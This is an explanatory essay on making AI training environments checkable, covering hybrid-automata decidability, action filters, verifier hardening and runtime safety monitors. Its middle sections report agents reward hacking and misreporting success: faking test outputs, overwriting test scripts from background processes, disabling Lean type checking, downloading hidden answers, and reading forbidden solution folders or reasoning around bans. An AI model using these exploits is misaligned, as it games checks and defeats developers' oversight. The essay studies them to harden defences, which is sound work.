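Without the reset rule, one stopwatch is enough to make reachability undecidable. A stopwatch is a clock that can pause and resume from the same reading. The proof stores a counter value u as a clock reading of 2¹⁻ᵘ seconds, so the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 1, ½ and ¼. To subtract 1 from the counter, the automaton doubles the reading x in a four-second round.

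1. At the start of the round, the clock and the stopwatch both read x, and the stopwatch is paused.
2. The clock reaches 4 after 4 − x seconds. At that moment the stopwatch starts again.
3. The round has x seconds left, so at the end the stopwatch reads x + x = 2x.
4. The automaton copies this reading back to the clock.

The automaton adds 1 by halving the reading with a similar trick. With two such counters, it can run any program. Storing the number 40 requires readings accurate to about two trillionths of a second, so the construction depends on perfect precision as much as the billiard computer did.

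Reachability is also undecidable if the automaton has clocks and just one variable that runs at a different speed, and can either compare two variables or copy one to another. Henzinger and colleagues name two factors that make reachability decidable: each variable behaves independently of the others, and a variable is reset whenever its range of rates changes.

### Where contact breaks the rules

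Almost everything that happens when solid bodies touch violates at least one of those conditions.

| What happens | Why it is outside the decidable class |
|---|---|
| A body falls | Its height changes at a rate that depends on another variable, its speed |
| A ball bounces | Its new speed is a multiple of the old one, so it is not reset to a value from a fixed range |
| Two moving bodies touch | Detecting this means comparing their positions |
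| An agent pushes a box and lets go | The box stops and starts while keeping its position, like a stopwatch |
| A body slides with friction | The friction depends on how hard the surfaces press together |
| A body tips over | Its corners move according to sines and cosines of its angle |

The pushed box may be the most surprising entry, because it involves no complicated physics. If an agent pushes a box along a track at one metre per second, the distance the box has travelled in metres equals the reading in seconds of a stopwatch that runs only while the agent is pushing.

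As with the Mario levels, a particular case can still be easy. If a ball keeps 80% of its speed at each bounce and nothing else slows it down, it rises to 64% of its previous height each time, so a ball dropped from 10 metres rises to 6.4 metres and then to about 4.1. But no general algorithm covers all systems with these features, and a designer who adds a second ball or a ramp may have to redo the analysis.

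Henzinger and colleagues point out that rectangular automata can also approximate more complicated motion conservatively, meaning that the approximation allows everything the original does and possibly more. Suppose a box slides to a halt from 2 metres per second, slowing steadily over one second, so that it travels exactly 1 metre. A rectangular model could only restrict its speed to between 0 and 2 metres per second, which allows it to travel anywhere from 0 to 2 metres. A search of this model can prove that the box won't hit a wall 3 metres away, but it raises a false alarm if the wall is 1.5 metres away.

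A designer can reduce such alarms by splitting the slide into fast and slow modes. But the speed range then changes without a position reset, so the model is no longer initialised and the search may never end.

### Allowing a small error

Another way to regain decidability is to ask a less exact question. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, allow almost any equations of motion, including sines, exponentials and air resistance, but the designer has to limit the search to a bounded range for each quantity, at most k mode changes, and at most M seconds in each mode.

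The limit on mode changes is necessary even when the total time is short. In the simple model of the ball that keeps 80% of its speed at each bounce, the bounces get closer and closer together, and infinitely many happen within about 13 seconds.

The designer also chooses a small positive number δ. The algorithm then returns one of two answers:

- *safe*, meaning that the system cannot reach the bad states within the limits;
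- *δ-unsafe*, meaning that it could reach them if someone changed the numerical conditions in its description by up to δ.

If both are true, the algorithm may return either. This freedom makes the problem decidable. A computer can calculate two real numbers to more and more digits, but if they are equal, it may never confirm that they are. With a tolerance of δ, it can stop once it has enough digits.

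Suppose someone drops a ball from 10 metres and it loses no energy. Can it ever rise above 10 metres? The exact answer is no, but the slightest error would change it, so the algorithm may return *δ-unsafe*. If the question is whether the ball can exceed 10.5 metres after one bounce, and δ is 0.01, the algorithm has to return *safe*. Over many bounces, the permitted errors could add up to half a metre, and the designer would then need a smaller δ.

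An answer of *safe* is exact, and only the warning, *δ-unsafe*, is approximate. Gao and colleagues argue for treating a δ-unsafe system as unsafe anyway, because real systems are always subject to small disturbances. This is reasonable for a robot, but a digital simulator repeats its calculations exactly, so the warning may concern something that cannot happen in it.

The method works on models far beyond the rectangular class, including a quadcopter, an electronic oscillator and a heart with an irregular beat. For a single ball with air resistance, the researchers' tool took 8 seconds to examine 10 mode changes and 39 seconds to examine 20. The deepest search in their experiments covered 23 mode changes. In the worst case, running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. An episode of hide-and-seek has 240 steps and several agents, boxes and ramps, any of which may touch, so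 a full physics engine looks out of reach for this tool.

A hybrid automaton normally describes the physics that the designers intended, but the agent trains in a simulator whose code only approximates it. Karl Sims's creatures swam by twitching because Euler's method adds energy that the equations of motion do not. A correct proof about those equations would have missed the exploit. To find it, the designer would have to model the simulator's update rule, including its time step and rounding, and the search would have to follow each update as another transition.

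### Someone has to read the list

Even when a search finishes, it finds only ways to get reward. Nothing in the grid code or the reward machine specifies that pushing the box out through a corner is cheating, and in another game, clearing boxes off the grid might be the goal. A critic can therefore object that restricting the environment does not help with the hardest part of the problem, which is deciding what the designers wanted.

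This is true, but the search makes the judgement much easier, because recognising an unintended solution, such as box surfing, is usually easier than predicting it. On the grid, the designer has to consider two endings, one of which is obviously wrong. Without a search, they would have to imagine the hole in advance or wait for an agent to use it.

The advantage shrinks as environments grow. With the original reward machine, which lets the agent push the box off the mark again, the grid has many more rewarded endings, because the box can be almost anywhere when the agent reaches the door. Krishna and Trivedi call the general problem state-space explosion, in which the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Some techniques limit this growth. For example, a program can treat arrangements that differ only by swapping identical boxes as the same, which for ten boxes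 merges up to 3,628,800 arrangements into one. But even if a computer could list a million endings quickly, the list would be too long to be useful to a human reader.

The designer would then have to group the endings, or write a rule such as "the box is on the grid in every rewarded ending" and have the program report violations. But then the designer again needs to think of the right rule. The model must also include whatever would reveal the fault, such as the force actually applied in the braking example.

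### A world too simple to learn from

The more serious objection is that an environment simple enough to check may not be worth training in. An agent that has mastered the box-and-door grid has learned nothing about grip, balance or friction, and would be useless in a warehouse. The features that break the rules for decidability are largely the ones a robot most needs to learn about. Similarly, a coding agent needs a real compiler and file system, and it would be impractical to rewrite these as a finite automaton with a few thousand states.

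The objection is weak for some tasks. Board games are already discrete, so a restricted language can describe them completely. In some physical systems, the part that matters most is also simple. Kamireddy describes a model of the heart built from timed automata, which researchers used to verify pacemakers. The model leaves out blood, muscle and almost everything else about the heart, but a pacemaker mainly responds to the timing of electrical signals, which the automata's clocks can represent well.

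If a task needs a richer world, a designer can train the agent in a detailed simulator and check the reward in a simple model of it, using the same reward machine in both. Suppose the detailed simulator has a robot, a box and a floor with friction, and the simple model is the grid. The designer searches the grid for unintended ways to earn reward, repairs the reward machine, and then trains the robot in the detailed simulator.

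This would catch the flaw in the original reward machine. However, a proof that some label sequence can never occur carries over to the detailed simulator only if the simple model allows every label sequence that the simulator can produce. The ordinary grid does not meet this condition, because if a bug in the contact code makes the box jump to the mark, no run on the grid corresponds to it.

A designer could make the model more permissive and let the box move to any cell at any time, for any reason. The model would then include the bug and every other fault, known or unknown, that moves the box. But the search would immediately find that the agent can get the reward without touching the box, so the designer could no longer prove that the agent does the work.

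Some results hold even in this very permissive model. If the agent itself moves at most one cell per step, it needs at least six steps to reach the door from its starting position, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it can never earn more than 0.59. This bound holds in every simulator where the labels are correct and the agent's movement is limited in this way, however bad the code that moves the box. If a glitch moved the box, the agent could save effort, but it could not earn a higher reward than the intended solution gives.

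In between, the designer can look for a weak assumption that still rules out the worst faults, such as "the box never moves unless the agent is next to it". It is much easier to test than the whole simulator, and a program can check for violations while the agent trains.

Each model can also be used to correct the other. Krishna and Trivedi describe a method that automatically refines the simple model using each counterexample from the search, so the first version need not be very accurate. If the search finds an unintended way to get reward, an engineer can replay it in the detailed simulator. If it works there, it is a real exploit. If not, the simple model is too permissive and needs another restriction. When a trained agent does something that the simple model rules out, the model is missing a behaviour and the designer has to add it. Box surfing would have been such a case, since a designer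 who believed that agents could only push boxes while standing on the floor would have written that belief into the simple model too.

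## Is it enough to restrict what the agent can send?

A designer who needs a real compiler or detailed physics can leave it as it is and restrict the agent's access to it. This is closer to what language-theoretic security recommends. Its researchers want a web server, for example, to have an exact definition of the input it accepts and to check each input in full before acting on any of it. They don't ask for the server itself to be rewritten as a finite-state machine. *LANGSEC explained in a few slogans* calls this "Full Recognition Before Processing!" The opposite is a "shotgun parser", which scatters its checks through the code and may act on half a message before finding the other half malformed. In the O'Reilly interview *Meredith Patterson on using language to build trustworthy systems*, Patterson explains that rejecting all input outside the definition is a way of having all behaviour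 defined.

In a training environment, the agent's actions go to the environment and its finished work goes to the verifier. A designer can restrict both.

### Limiting the actions

The box-and-door grid already has a very small input language of up, down, left and right. An agent with a command line can send any text the shell will run. A designer could instead offer a few tools with typed parameters, such as a file editor that accepts only paths inside the project folder.

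*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) formalises this idea to protect agents from malicious instructions hidden in documents. It defines a finite set of action types, a type system for their parameters, and a function σ that returns *allow* or *deny* for each proposed action, given its context. The model proposes an action, an ordinary program computes σ, and a trusted adapter carries out the action only if σ returns *allow*. If the program is correct and every action goes through it, no sequence of model outputs can cause a denied action. This guarantee holds for any agent, as does the cap on a reward machine's total reward.

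The guarantee is much weaker if a permitted tool runs code that the agent wrote, as a coding agent's tools must. The slides *Stopping 0 Days with Formal Languages* cite Rice's theorem and the halting problem as reasons why nobody can, in general, judge the effects of Turing-complete input in advance. So the container has to limit what the code can do.

Some developers block known bad actions instead of listing permitted ones. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a training system that can block tool calls before they run, using rules based on hacks the developers had observed. This leaves agents free to download legitimate packages, but it also allows any hack nobody has seen yet.

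Written prohibitions are weaker still. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder containing the solution and the tests to 89 command-line tasks. With no warning in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened these files in 47.7% of runs. It opened them in 59.8% when the prompt told it to avoid unintended solutions, and in 16.3% when the prompt explicitly forbade reading the folder. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened them under the explicit ban. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the ban covered reading the files but not running them. File permissions that deny all access to the folder do not depend on how the agent interprets the prompt.

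### Limiting what reaches the verifier

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,860 command-line tasks and told them to pass the tests without doing the work. The resulting dataset contains 3,632 successful hacks in 331 environments. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. One hack replaced the program that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines, and the tests ran the script and passed.

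A separate verifier prevents this by running in a fresh container and receiving only the output files the designer listed, so the fake program never reaches it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes verifiers that also rebuild the agent's program from source and run it as a user who cannot write the reward file or read the expected answers. These verifiers terminate the agent's processes before computing the reward.

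A separate verifier does not prevent the most common type of hack in Terminal Wrench. In 2,243 hacks, or 62%, the agent submitted a program that passed the tests without doing anything meaningful, compared with 428 in which it replaced or altered binaries or system tools. (A hack can belong to several categories.) A separate verifier will still receive the submitted program, because it is a permitted file in a permitted place.

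*RECEIPT* (2026) shows how much an exact reward rule can depend on restricted access. Its system looks for cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in another person's browser. When the agent judged its own success, 45% of the flaws it confirmed were real. Checking instead whether the code had run in a browser lowered the figure to 9%, because the agent often changed the server's database or files directly to trigger the check. Isolating the environment raised the figure to 19%, limiting what the agent could submit as proof raised it to 44%, and separating the user roles raised it to 100%.

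### The hacker-fixer loop

Designers can also try to find and repair a verifier's weaknesses automatically. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) do this by repeating three steps.

1. A model called the hacker gets up to three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task. It can read the verifier's code.
2. If it succeeds, a second model, the fixer, changes the verifier or the environment to block the exploit.
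3. A solver attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the change only if the solver still passes.

The loop ends when all three attacks fail or after ten rounds. Tasks that use the same test code can share repairs. The hacker and fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash. Zhong and colleagues tested the results with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not see the verifier.

The experiments used two collections of tasks, KernelBench and Terminal Bench. In KernelBench, the agent writes a program for a graphics processor, and its reward is the speedup over a reference program. One known exploit replaces the clock function with one that always returns zero. When the attacker received descriptions of published exploits like this, hardening reduced its success rate from 62% to 0%. On 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, hardening reduced it only from 50% to 39%. Without the descriptions,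 the rate fell from 76% to 0% on KernelBench and from 39% to 17% on Terminal Bench.

The difference could be due to how much the agent can access. A KernelBench agent submits one Python file, while the Terminal Bench tests ran in the container where the agent had been working. All eight published Terminal Bench exploits take advantage of this, for example by replacing the shell that starts the tests. The most successful one leaves a program running in the background that overwrites the test script when it appears, so improving the tests does little to stop it. It worked in 87% of attempts before hardening and 73% afterwards.

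But the two experiments also differed in other ways. KernelBench's 100 tasks share one verifier, so Zhong and colleagues pooled repairs from 45 tasks and measured the result on a single task. Each Terminal Bench task, by contrast, needs its own tests. The 39% also includes some honest solutions, since an AI judge classified 10% of the passing attacks as legitimate.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the noisier Terminal Bench results to the variety of tasks and exploits. They add that people found the eight published exploits, some of which needed creative leaps that their hacker missed. They also note that some tasks cannot be checked from inside a container. For example, one task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

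### Adding a separate verifier

A later paper by an overlapping team, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of access directly. The team moved the verifier to its own container before starting the loop. To find which files the verifier needs, their system runs a reference solution in a disposable container, records which files changed, adds the paths mentioned in the tests, and filters out temporary files. The first list is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole working directory.

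The hacker can read both this list and the verifier's code, and the fixer can change either. Each repair must pass a review, accept every stored honest solution that can be replayed, and let a new solver complete the task without hints. The loop runs for up to 15 rounds. GPT-5.6 Luna hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, then attacked them. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

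| Type of attempt | Original | Separation only | Loop only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| Attack without hints | 69.9 | 30.1 | 33.3 | 12.1 |
| Attack with published exploits | 95.4 | 18.3 | 82.0 | 5.2 |
| Attack with the verifier's code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 92.8 | 63.1 |

The loop alone lowered the success rate of the same eight published exploits by 13 percentage points, close to the 11 points in the earlier experiment, while separation alone lowered it by 77. This is good evidence that the exploits kept working on Terminal Bench mainly because the agent and the tests shared a container. Some of the drop may have come from the hints distracting the attackers, since after separation the attackers with hints did worse than those without.

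Separation made almost no difference to attackers who had read the verifier's code, because they could look for wrong answers that the tests would accept. Likewise, on 53 KernelBench tasks with both defences, Opus 5 never succeeded without the verifier's code but succeeded in 81.1% of attempts with it. The earlier 0% therefore also depended on the attackers not having seen the code.

### When the permitted output is a program

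One of the Terminal Bench tasks was to repair a function in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. At first the verifier received the whole working directory, so the hacker could submit its own tests in place of the real ones. The fixer then restricted the submission to the one file that needed repair. But the verifier still had to run the code in that file, and the hacker's code made the function that the tests used to compare numbers do nothing. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, but the hacker's code found and overwrote that too. The fixer then put the comparisons directly in the tests, and later fixes dealt with code that skipped tests or ended them early.

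*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exploit in a Lean task with a separate verifier. The agent submitted source code that turned off the kernel's type checking, along with an invalid proof. The verifier rebuilt the project exactly as submitted and awarded full marks. A verifier that passed only the finished proof expression to its own kernel, as comparator does, would have rejected the proof. Designers can therefore apply the principle of least power to the output as well, by asking for a proof expression, a table or a list of numbers where the task allows it.

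Restricting what the agent can send doesn't show how the agent produced it. In another of their examples, the agent had to work out which telecom records referred to the same entity. It downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository and submitted a correct file to the verifier, in the required format and by the permitted route. Blocking network access would have prevented this, but without that block, detecting the hack requires examining the agent's actions. Bercovich and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 as a monitor for hacks of all kinds. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest sessions, it caught 82% of hacks when given the agent's reasoning and 44% when given only the commands and their results.

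Zheng and colleagues compared six standard isolation methods. A separate verifier removed most of the exposure to tampering and leaks, but no method helped with verifiers that award a pass when something goes wrong, or with tests that check too little.

### Permitted actions in hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek agents surfed on boxes by applying only permitted forces, so even a perfect input filter would not have stopped them. The fault was in how the physics engine handled those forces.

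The designers could have removed the grabbing action, but the hiders needed it to move boxes for their shelters. They could also have banned agents from pushing themselves while holding a box they were standing on, but a filter that receives only actions cannot detect where an agent is standing. A filter that also receives positions is effectively a new rule of the environment, and someone has to know about box surfing to write it. The Q*bert agent likewise needed only ordinary moves to trigger the bug between levels.

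Restricting input works when the environment accepts values it cannot handle. In the small braking model, rejecting a force of 16, which the simulator recorded as 0, would remove the exploit without affecting the intended solution.

Erik Poll makes a related distinction in security between flaws in how a program processes its input and flaws in how it forwards input to another service, as when a web application passes text to a database that runs part of it as a command. He lists simple input languages and complete parsing as remedies for processing flaws. Box surfing is more like a forwarding flaw, because the action interface correctly passed on a valid force and the engine responded in a way nobody wanted. Bhattarai and Vu accept a similar limit in their gate, which can stop an agent from sending emails but does not stop a harmful email if the user is allowed to send emails.

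### What each restriction costs

Rewriting an environment in a weak language removes much of what the agent was supposed to learn. Restricting access keeps the real compiler or physics engine, but it can make legitimate solutions fail. In the first KernelBench experiment, the repairs blocked a standard PyTorch function for loading custom graphics code, even though the task's instructions demonstrated its use. The loop did not detect this because its solver was a fixed reference solution that never called the function. The final verifier rejected every honest solution. Zhong and colleagues then had the fixer relax two defences, which restored Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate to 98% while the success rate of known attacks stayed at 0%.

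On Terminal Bench, where a model acted as the solver, honest success still fell from 76% to 65%. In a task to debug a logistic regression classifier, the fixer added tests that compared the program's gradients with a reference. These tests stopped agents from faking convergence but also rejected honest solutions that added regularisation, a standard technique.

Zeng and colleagues' extra checks prevented most of this damage. Opus 5's honest success rate on Terminal Bench was 91.2% with the checks and 71.2% without. In one task, all 11 stored solutions passed after a repair, but a new solver had put part of its program in a second file that was no longer on the output list. The system rejected the repair, and the fixer added the file to the list. The checks were less effective on 155 automatically generated tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

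Rejecting a good solution does more harm in training than in a test, because if other attempts at the same task earn a reward, training makes the rejected solution less likely in future. However, the recorded model fees averaged only $1.45 per Terminal Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, which is probably far less than the cost of rebuilding each environment in a restricted language.

### Three failed attacks are not a proof

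A gate that executes only allowed actions, or a container that passes on only listed files, can give a guarantee that holds for every agent. This guarantee relies on the gate or container software working correctly. The hardened tests behind that boundary have no such guarantee, because they have resisted only particular attackers.

The loop can label a task "robust" after three failed attacks in a row. An attack that works 10% of the time will fail three times in a row 73% of the time. In one KernelBench task, the loop stopped after five repairs, and Opus 5 then found another exploit. Its program did the calculation on the CPU, while the verifier timed only work on the GPU. Zeng and colleagues call "robust" an empirical stopping point, not a security guarantee.

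The 0% results on KernelBench have the same limitation. Zhong and colleagues tested the final verifier with 49 unhinted attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro. An exploit that works in 1% of attempts has a 61% chance of never succeeding in 49 independent attempts. In a training step as large as Xiaomi's, with 25,088 sessions, the same exploit would succeed about 250 times.

Those attackers also received no feedback from the verifier, whereas an agent in training receives a reward for every attempt and can gradually learn what the verifier accepts without reading its code. The success rates of attackers who had read the code may therefore be a better guide to a long training run than the 0%. Zeng and colleagues leave using their loop during reinforcement learning to future work.

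## What can be done about the physical world?

A container or an action filter works because its designer can list the ways into and out of the software. There is no complete list for a physical device, because heat, vibration, radio waves and changes in the power supply can all affect it. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator that found a radio receiver instead, because the circuit could pick up a signal passing through the room.

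### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell supplied ten transistors and no capacitors. An evolutionary algorithm searched for a way to connect them. It tested each design on a real circuit board with programmable switches and scored the design on its measured output.

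For each circuit, the equipment took 20 readings at intervals of 100 microseconds, or 2 milliseconds in all. Let a be the average strength of the output, f its average frequency, and f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies among the readings. With k a constant, the score for any frequency above 60 Hz was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

The last bracket is largest when f is exactly 25 kHz. The ratio is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and smaller for one that wanders. At 60 Hz or below, the score was just a, so a circuit could score for a strong output even if it was noise. Layzell added this term because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so early searches that rewarded only oscillation had no partial successes to select.

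Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency changed rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, using the tracks printed on the circuit board as an aerial. The waves stayed steady enough during the 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

The reward was partly at fault. The radios produced 10 to 50 millivolts and the successful oscillators at least 100, so a rule that gave no reward below 100 millivolts would have separated them, but it would also have removed the small early rewards that got the search started. A longer sampling window might have worked better, but Layzell had no reason to want one before seeing the radios. He had already used the 60 Hz limit to exclude an outside signal he did expect, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

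A simulator would not have contained this exploit. Its programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences can affect the circuit and how, and nobody simulating an oscillator would include a nearby computer. Bird and Layzell conclude that a simulation cannot, in practice, evolve a truly new sensor. The only earlier device they know of that built its own sensors was also physical. In 1958, Gordon Pask grew iron threads in a dish of ferrous sulphate and rewarded useful growth with more electric current. In about half a day, the threads could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

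Once someone has discovered a trick, though, a simulator can often reproduce it. Some of Layzell's earlier circuits used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as a path to ground, and stopped working when someone unplugged it. The simulated circuit worked when Layzell added a resistor to represent the oscilloscope.

The real oscillators also depended on odd things. Some stopped working when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, although the laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected did not oscillate at all.

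The physical world differs from the simulators, games and containers that agents have exploited mainly in that nobody wrote its laws. The dynamics of those environments are code, which an engineer can read, repair or rewrite in a weaker language. For a physical device such as a transistor, a designer can restrict only a model of the laws that govern it. Any proof that a physical system is safe therefore assumes that the world behaves like the model.

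### Checking the model while the system runs

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for checking whether a safety proof applies to a real system. Engineers first prove that a controller is safe for a hybrid model of the system. Small programs called monitors then check whether the running system's behaviour still fits the model.

Their running example is a water tank. In a slightly simplified version, x is the amount of water in litres and m is the most the tank can hold. The controller chooses a flow f between −1 and 1 litres per second, and at most ε seconds pass before it can choose again. It may choose only flows that satisfy

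f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

The water can then rise by at most fε, which is no more than m − x, so the tank never overflows. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and now contains 99.5, and ε is one second. The controller may then add water at up to 0.5 litres per second. The proof covers every controller that obeys this limit, including one that a neural network has learned.

Reachability for hybrid automata is undecidable in general. Noise often makes it decidable, but Casagrande, Dreossi and Piazza (2012) point out in *Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator* that no algorithm can determine which automata are robust enough to benefit. Mitsch and Platzer use a theorem prover, in which engineers can supply the difficult steps for the particular system they are building, so they do not need a language in which every question is decidable.

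The prover also derives the monitors. If x⁻ is the previous reading and t is the time since then, the tank's behaviour fits the model when

- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x⁻)/ε, so the controller chose a permitted flow;
- x = x⁻ + ft, so the water rose or fell as expected;
- x⁻ and x are both at least 0, and t is between 0 and ε.

All the computationally intensive reasoning happens beforehand, so at run time the monitor only has to put sensor readings into an arithmetic formula. It is therefore about as restricted as a symbolic reward machine, even though the physics it checks is unrestricted.

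Mitsch and Platzer use three monitors. The controller monitor checks each proposed action and replaces a forbidden one with a fallback that engineers have proved safe. The model monitor compares the latest readings with the equations of motion. The prediction monitor checks whether an action would still be safe if the motion departed from the model by a stated amount.

The third monitor is necessary because the second can detect a departure only after it has happened. Suppose rain can add up to 0.1 litres per second to the tank. At 99.5 litres, a flow of 0.5 litres per second could bring the contents to 100.1 litres within a second, and the tank would overflow before the model monitor detected the problem. A prediction monitor that allows for the rain would limit the flow to 0.4 litres per second. Monitoring only for overflow would be worse still, since the alarm could sound only after the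 tank had failed.

Real readings never match an equation exactly, so the monitors need some tolerance. If it is too tight, the fallback will take over constantly, and if it is too loose, real faults will go unnoticed. A strict monitor based on the researchers' own simulation would also have failed on Layzell's circuits. The simulation did not oscillate, so the monitor would have rejected the genuine oscillators along with the radios.

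The guarantee also needs a limit on how far the world can depart from the model. If a burst pipe pours ten litres into the tank within a second, the prediction monitor will not have allowed for it. Mitsch and Platzer accept that nobody can guarantee safety without such a limit. The monitor can still detect the problem and start the fallback as early as possible, which may reduce the damage.

Errors in the monitoring software could also defeat the method. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) addressed this by generating verified executable programs from the verified model. They used three theorem provers and checked one of them inside another. Safety then depends on how closely the physical environment follows the model, which the monitors check at run time. The researchers evaluated the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware.

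### Learning within the proof

The same monitors can supervise an agent while it learns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer let the agent choose freely among the actions that the proof permits. A verified model usually permits many actions without identifying the best one, so the agent can still learn which of them works best.

At each step, the model monitor checks whether the last move fitted the model. If it did, the agent may take only actions that the controller monitor allows; otherwise, it may take any action. The argument for this is that a model that was just wrong about the world may also be wrong about which actions are safe, and a forbidden action could be the best way out.

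Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car following another car. The follower could accelerate, brake or keep its speed relative to the leader. They compared ordinary Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the future reward of each action in each state, with Q-learning restricted by the monitors. After 100,000 training steps, they tested each learned policy from 12,848 starting states. In the disturbed version, the simulator had a 5% chance of shifting the cars' relative position by two units, a disturbance the model did not include.

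| Method | Crashed | Lost the lead car | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Q-learning, disturbed | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |
| With monitors, disturbed | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |

Crashes remained rare when the model was slightly wrong, which is more informative than the undisturbed result because the proof already implied that the monitored car would never crash there. As the disturbance became more frequent, crashes increased, occurring from 18 starting states at a frequency of 25% and from 41 at 50%. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the agent, once the model had failed, for returning towards states that the model described, but this lowered the figures only slightly, to 16 and 34.

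The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because ordinary Q-learning still crashed from 82% of the starting states after training. The monitored car also fell behind the leader from 96% of them. Fulton and Platzer write that it did so less often than the ordinary car, but their figures show it did so more than five times as often. They proved that the cars never collide, a property that a car can satisfy by repeatedly falling behind.

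Allowing any action after a model failure could also create a bad incentive. Suppose an agent gets more reward by driving closer to the leader than the proof permits, and can make the model fail by skidding. Skidding would then free it from the restriction, so training might teach it to skid. The experiments could not reveal this, because the disturbances were random and the agent could not influence them. Switching to a verified fallback, as Mitsch and Platzer do, would remove the incentive.

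### Several models at once

A year later, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaced the single model with a set of candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. The agent may take an action only if every remaining candidate permits it. After each step, the agent discards any candidate that conflicts with what it observed.

Suppose a robot car is 20 metres from a wall, and its brakes slow it by either 2 or 4 metres per second every second. At speed v and deceleration b, the car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. While the correct value of b is unknown, the car has to allow for the weaker brakes and stay below about 8.9 metres per second. If a short test shows that the value is 4, the car can travel at up to 12.6 metres per second.

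One version of the method looks for such tests by choosing actions that are safe under every candidate but whose predicted results differ between candidates. Fulton and Platzer prove that if a suitable test is available in every state for every wrong candidate, the agent eventually rules out all but the true model. In systems without such tests, the agent stays safe but has to keep obeying restrictions it may not need.

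The safety proof is short. Observations never contradict the true model, so the agent never discards it. The agent therefore takes only actions that the true model permits, and the proof attached to that model shows that such actions are safe.

This argument requires the true model to be among the candidates from the start. If ice reduces the braking to 1 m/s², a car travelling at 8.9 m/s needs 40 metres to stop and will hit the wall. If the car had tested its brakes earlier, the test would have contradicted both candidates and left it with none. The algorithm as published would then permit every action, because a condition that all remaining models must meet is automatically true when no models remain. The theorem does not cover this case, so a designer would have to add a fallback.

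Designers can enlarge the set of candidate models with what Fulton and Platzer call verification-preserving model updates. Each update changes the equations of motion, the control program and the safety proof together. For example, one update adds a disturbance to the motion, and another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. These updates help with departures from the model that someone has foreseen. To cover Layzell's radio, for instance, the set would have needed a candidate model with a transmitter in the room.

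In a simulated test of the method, an unknown factor multiplied the car's relative acceleration. The factor changed only between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, while the 2018 method had 204. The new method also earned more reward. The researchers translated the monitors into Python by hand instead of using the verified process of Bohrer and colleagues, which would have produced the code automatically.

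### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes applying this kind of reasoning to advanced AI. In this framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may show that harm is impossible or that its probability is below some limit.

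The water tank example has all three parts on a small scale: an equation for the flow, the requirement that the tank never overflow, and a proof. The world model is the ambitious part of the proposal. Unlike a reward machine, a claim that an AI will not cause a disaster cannot be checked without a description of the world.

Research on trained agents shows the same division. The most mature tools examine one decision at a time, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026). For example, they can prove from a robot's neural network alone that it never outputs "forward" when the sensors report an obstacle directly ahead. Proving that the robot never collides with anything also requires a description of how it and its surroundings move that is either exact or broad enough to include everything that could happen.

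Cautious descriptions become less useful over longer periods. Suppose each step adds one centimetre of uncertainty to the robot's position. After 240 steps, the length of a hide-and-seek episode, the robot could be anywhere within 2.4 metres of its expected position, and we may no longer be able to prove that it avoids a nearby wall. Marzari and colleagues also report that shielding, which blocks unsafe actions at run time, has so far been shown to work mainly in small environments with discrete states.

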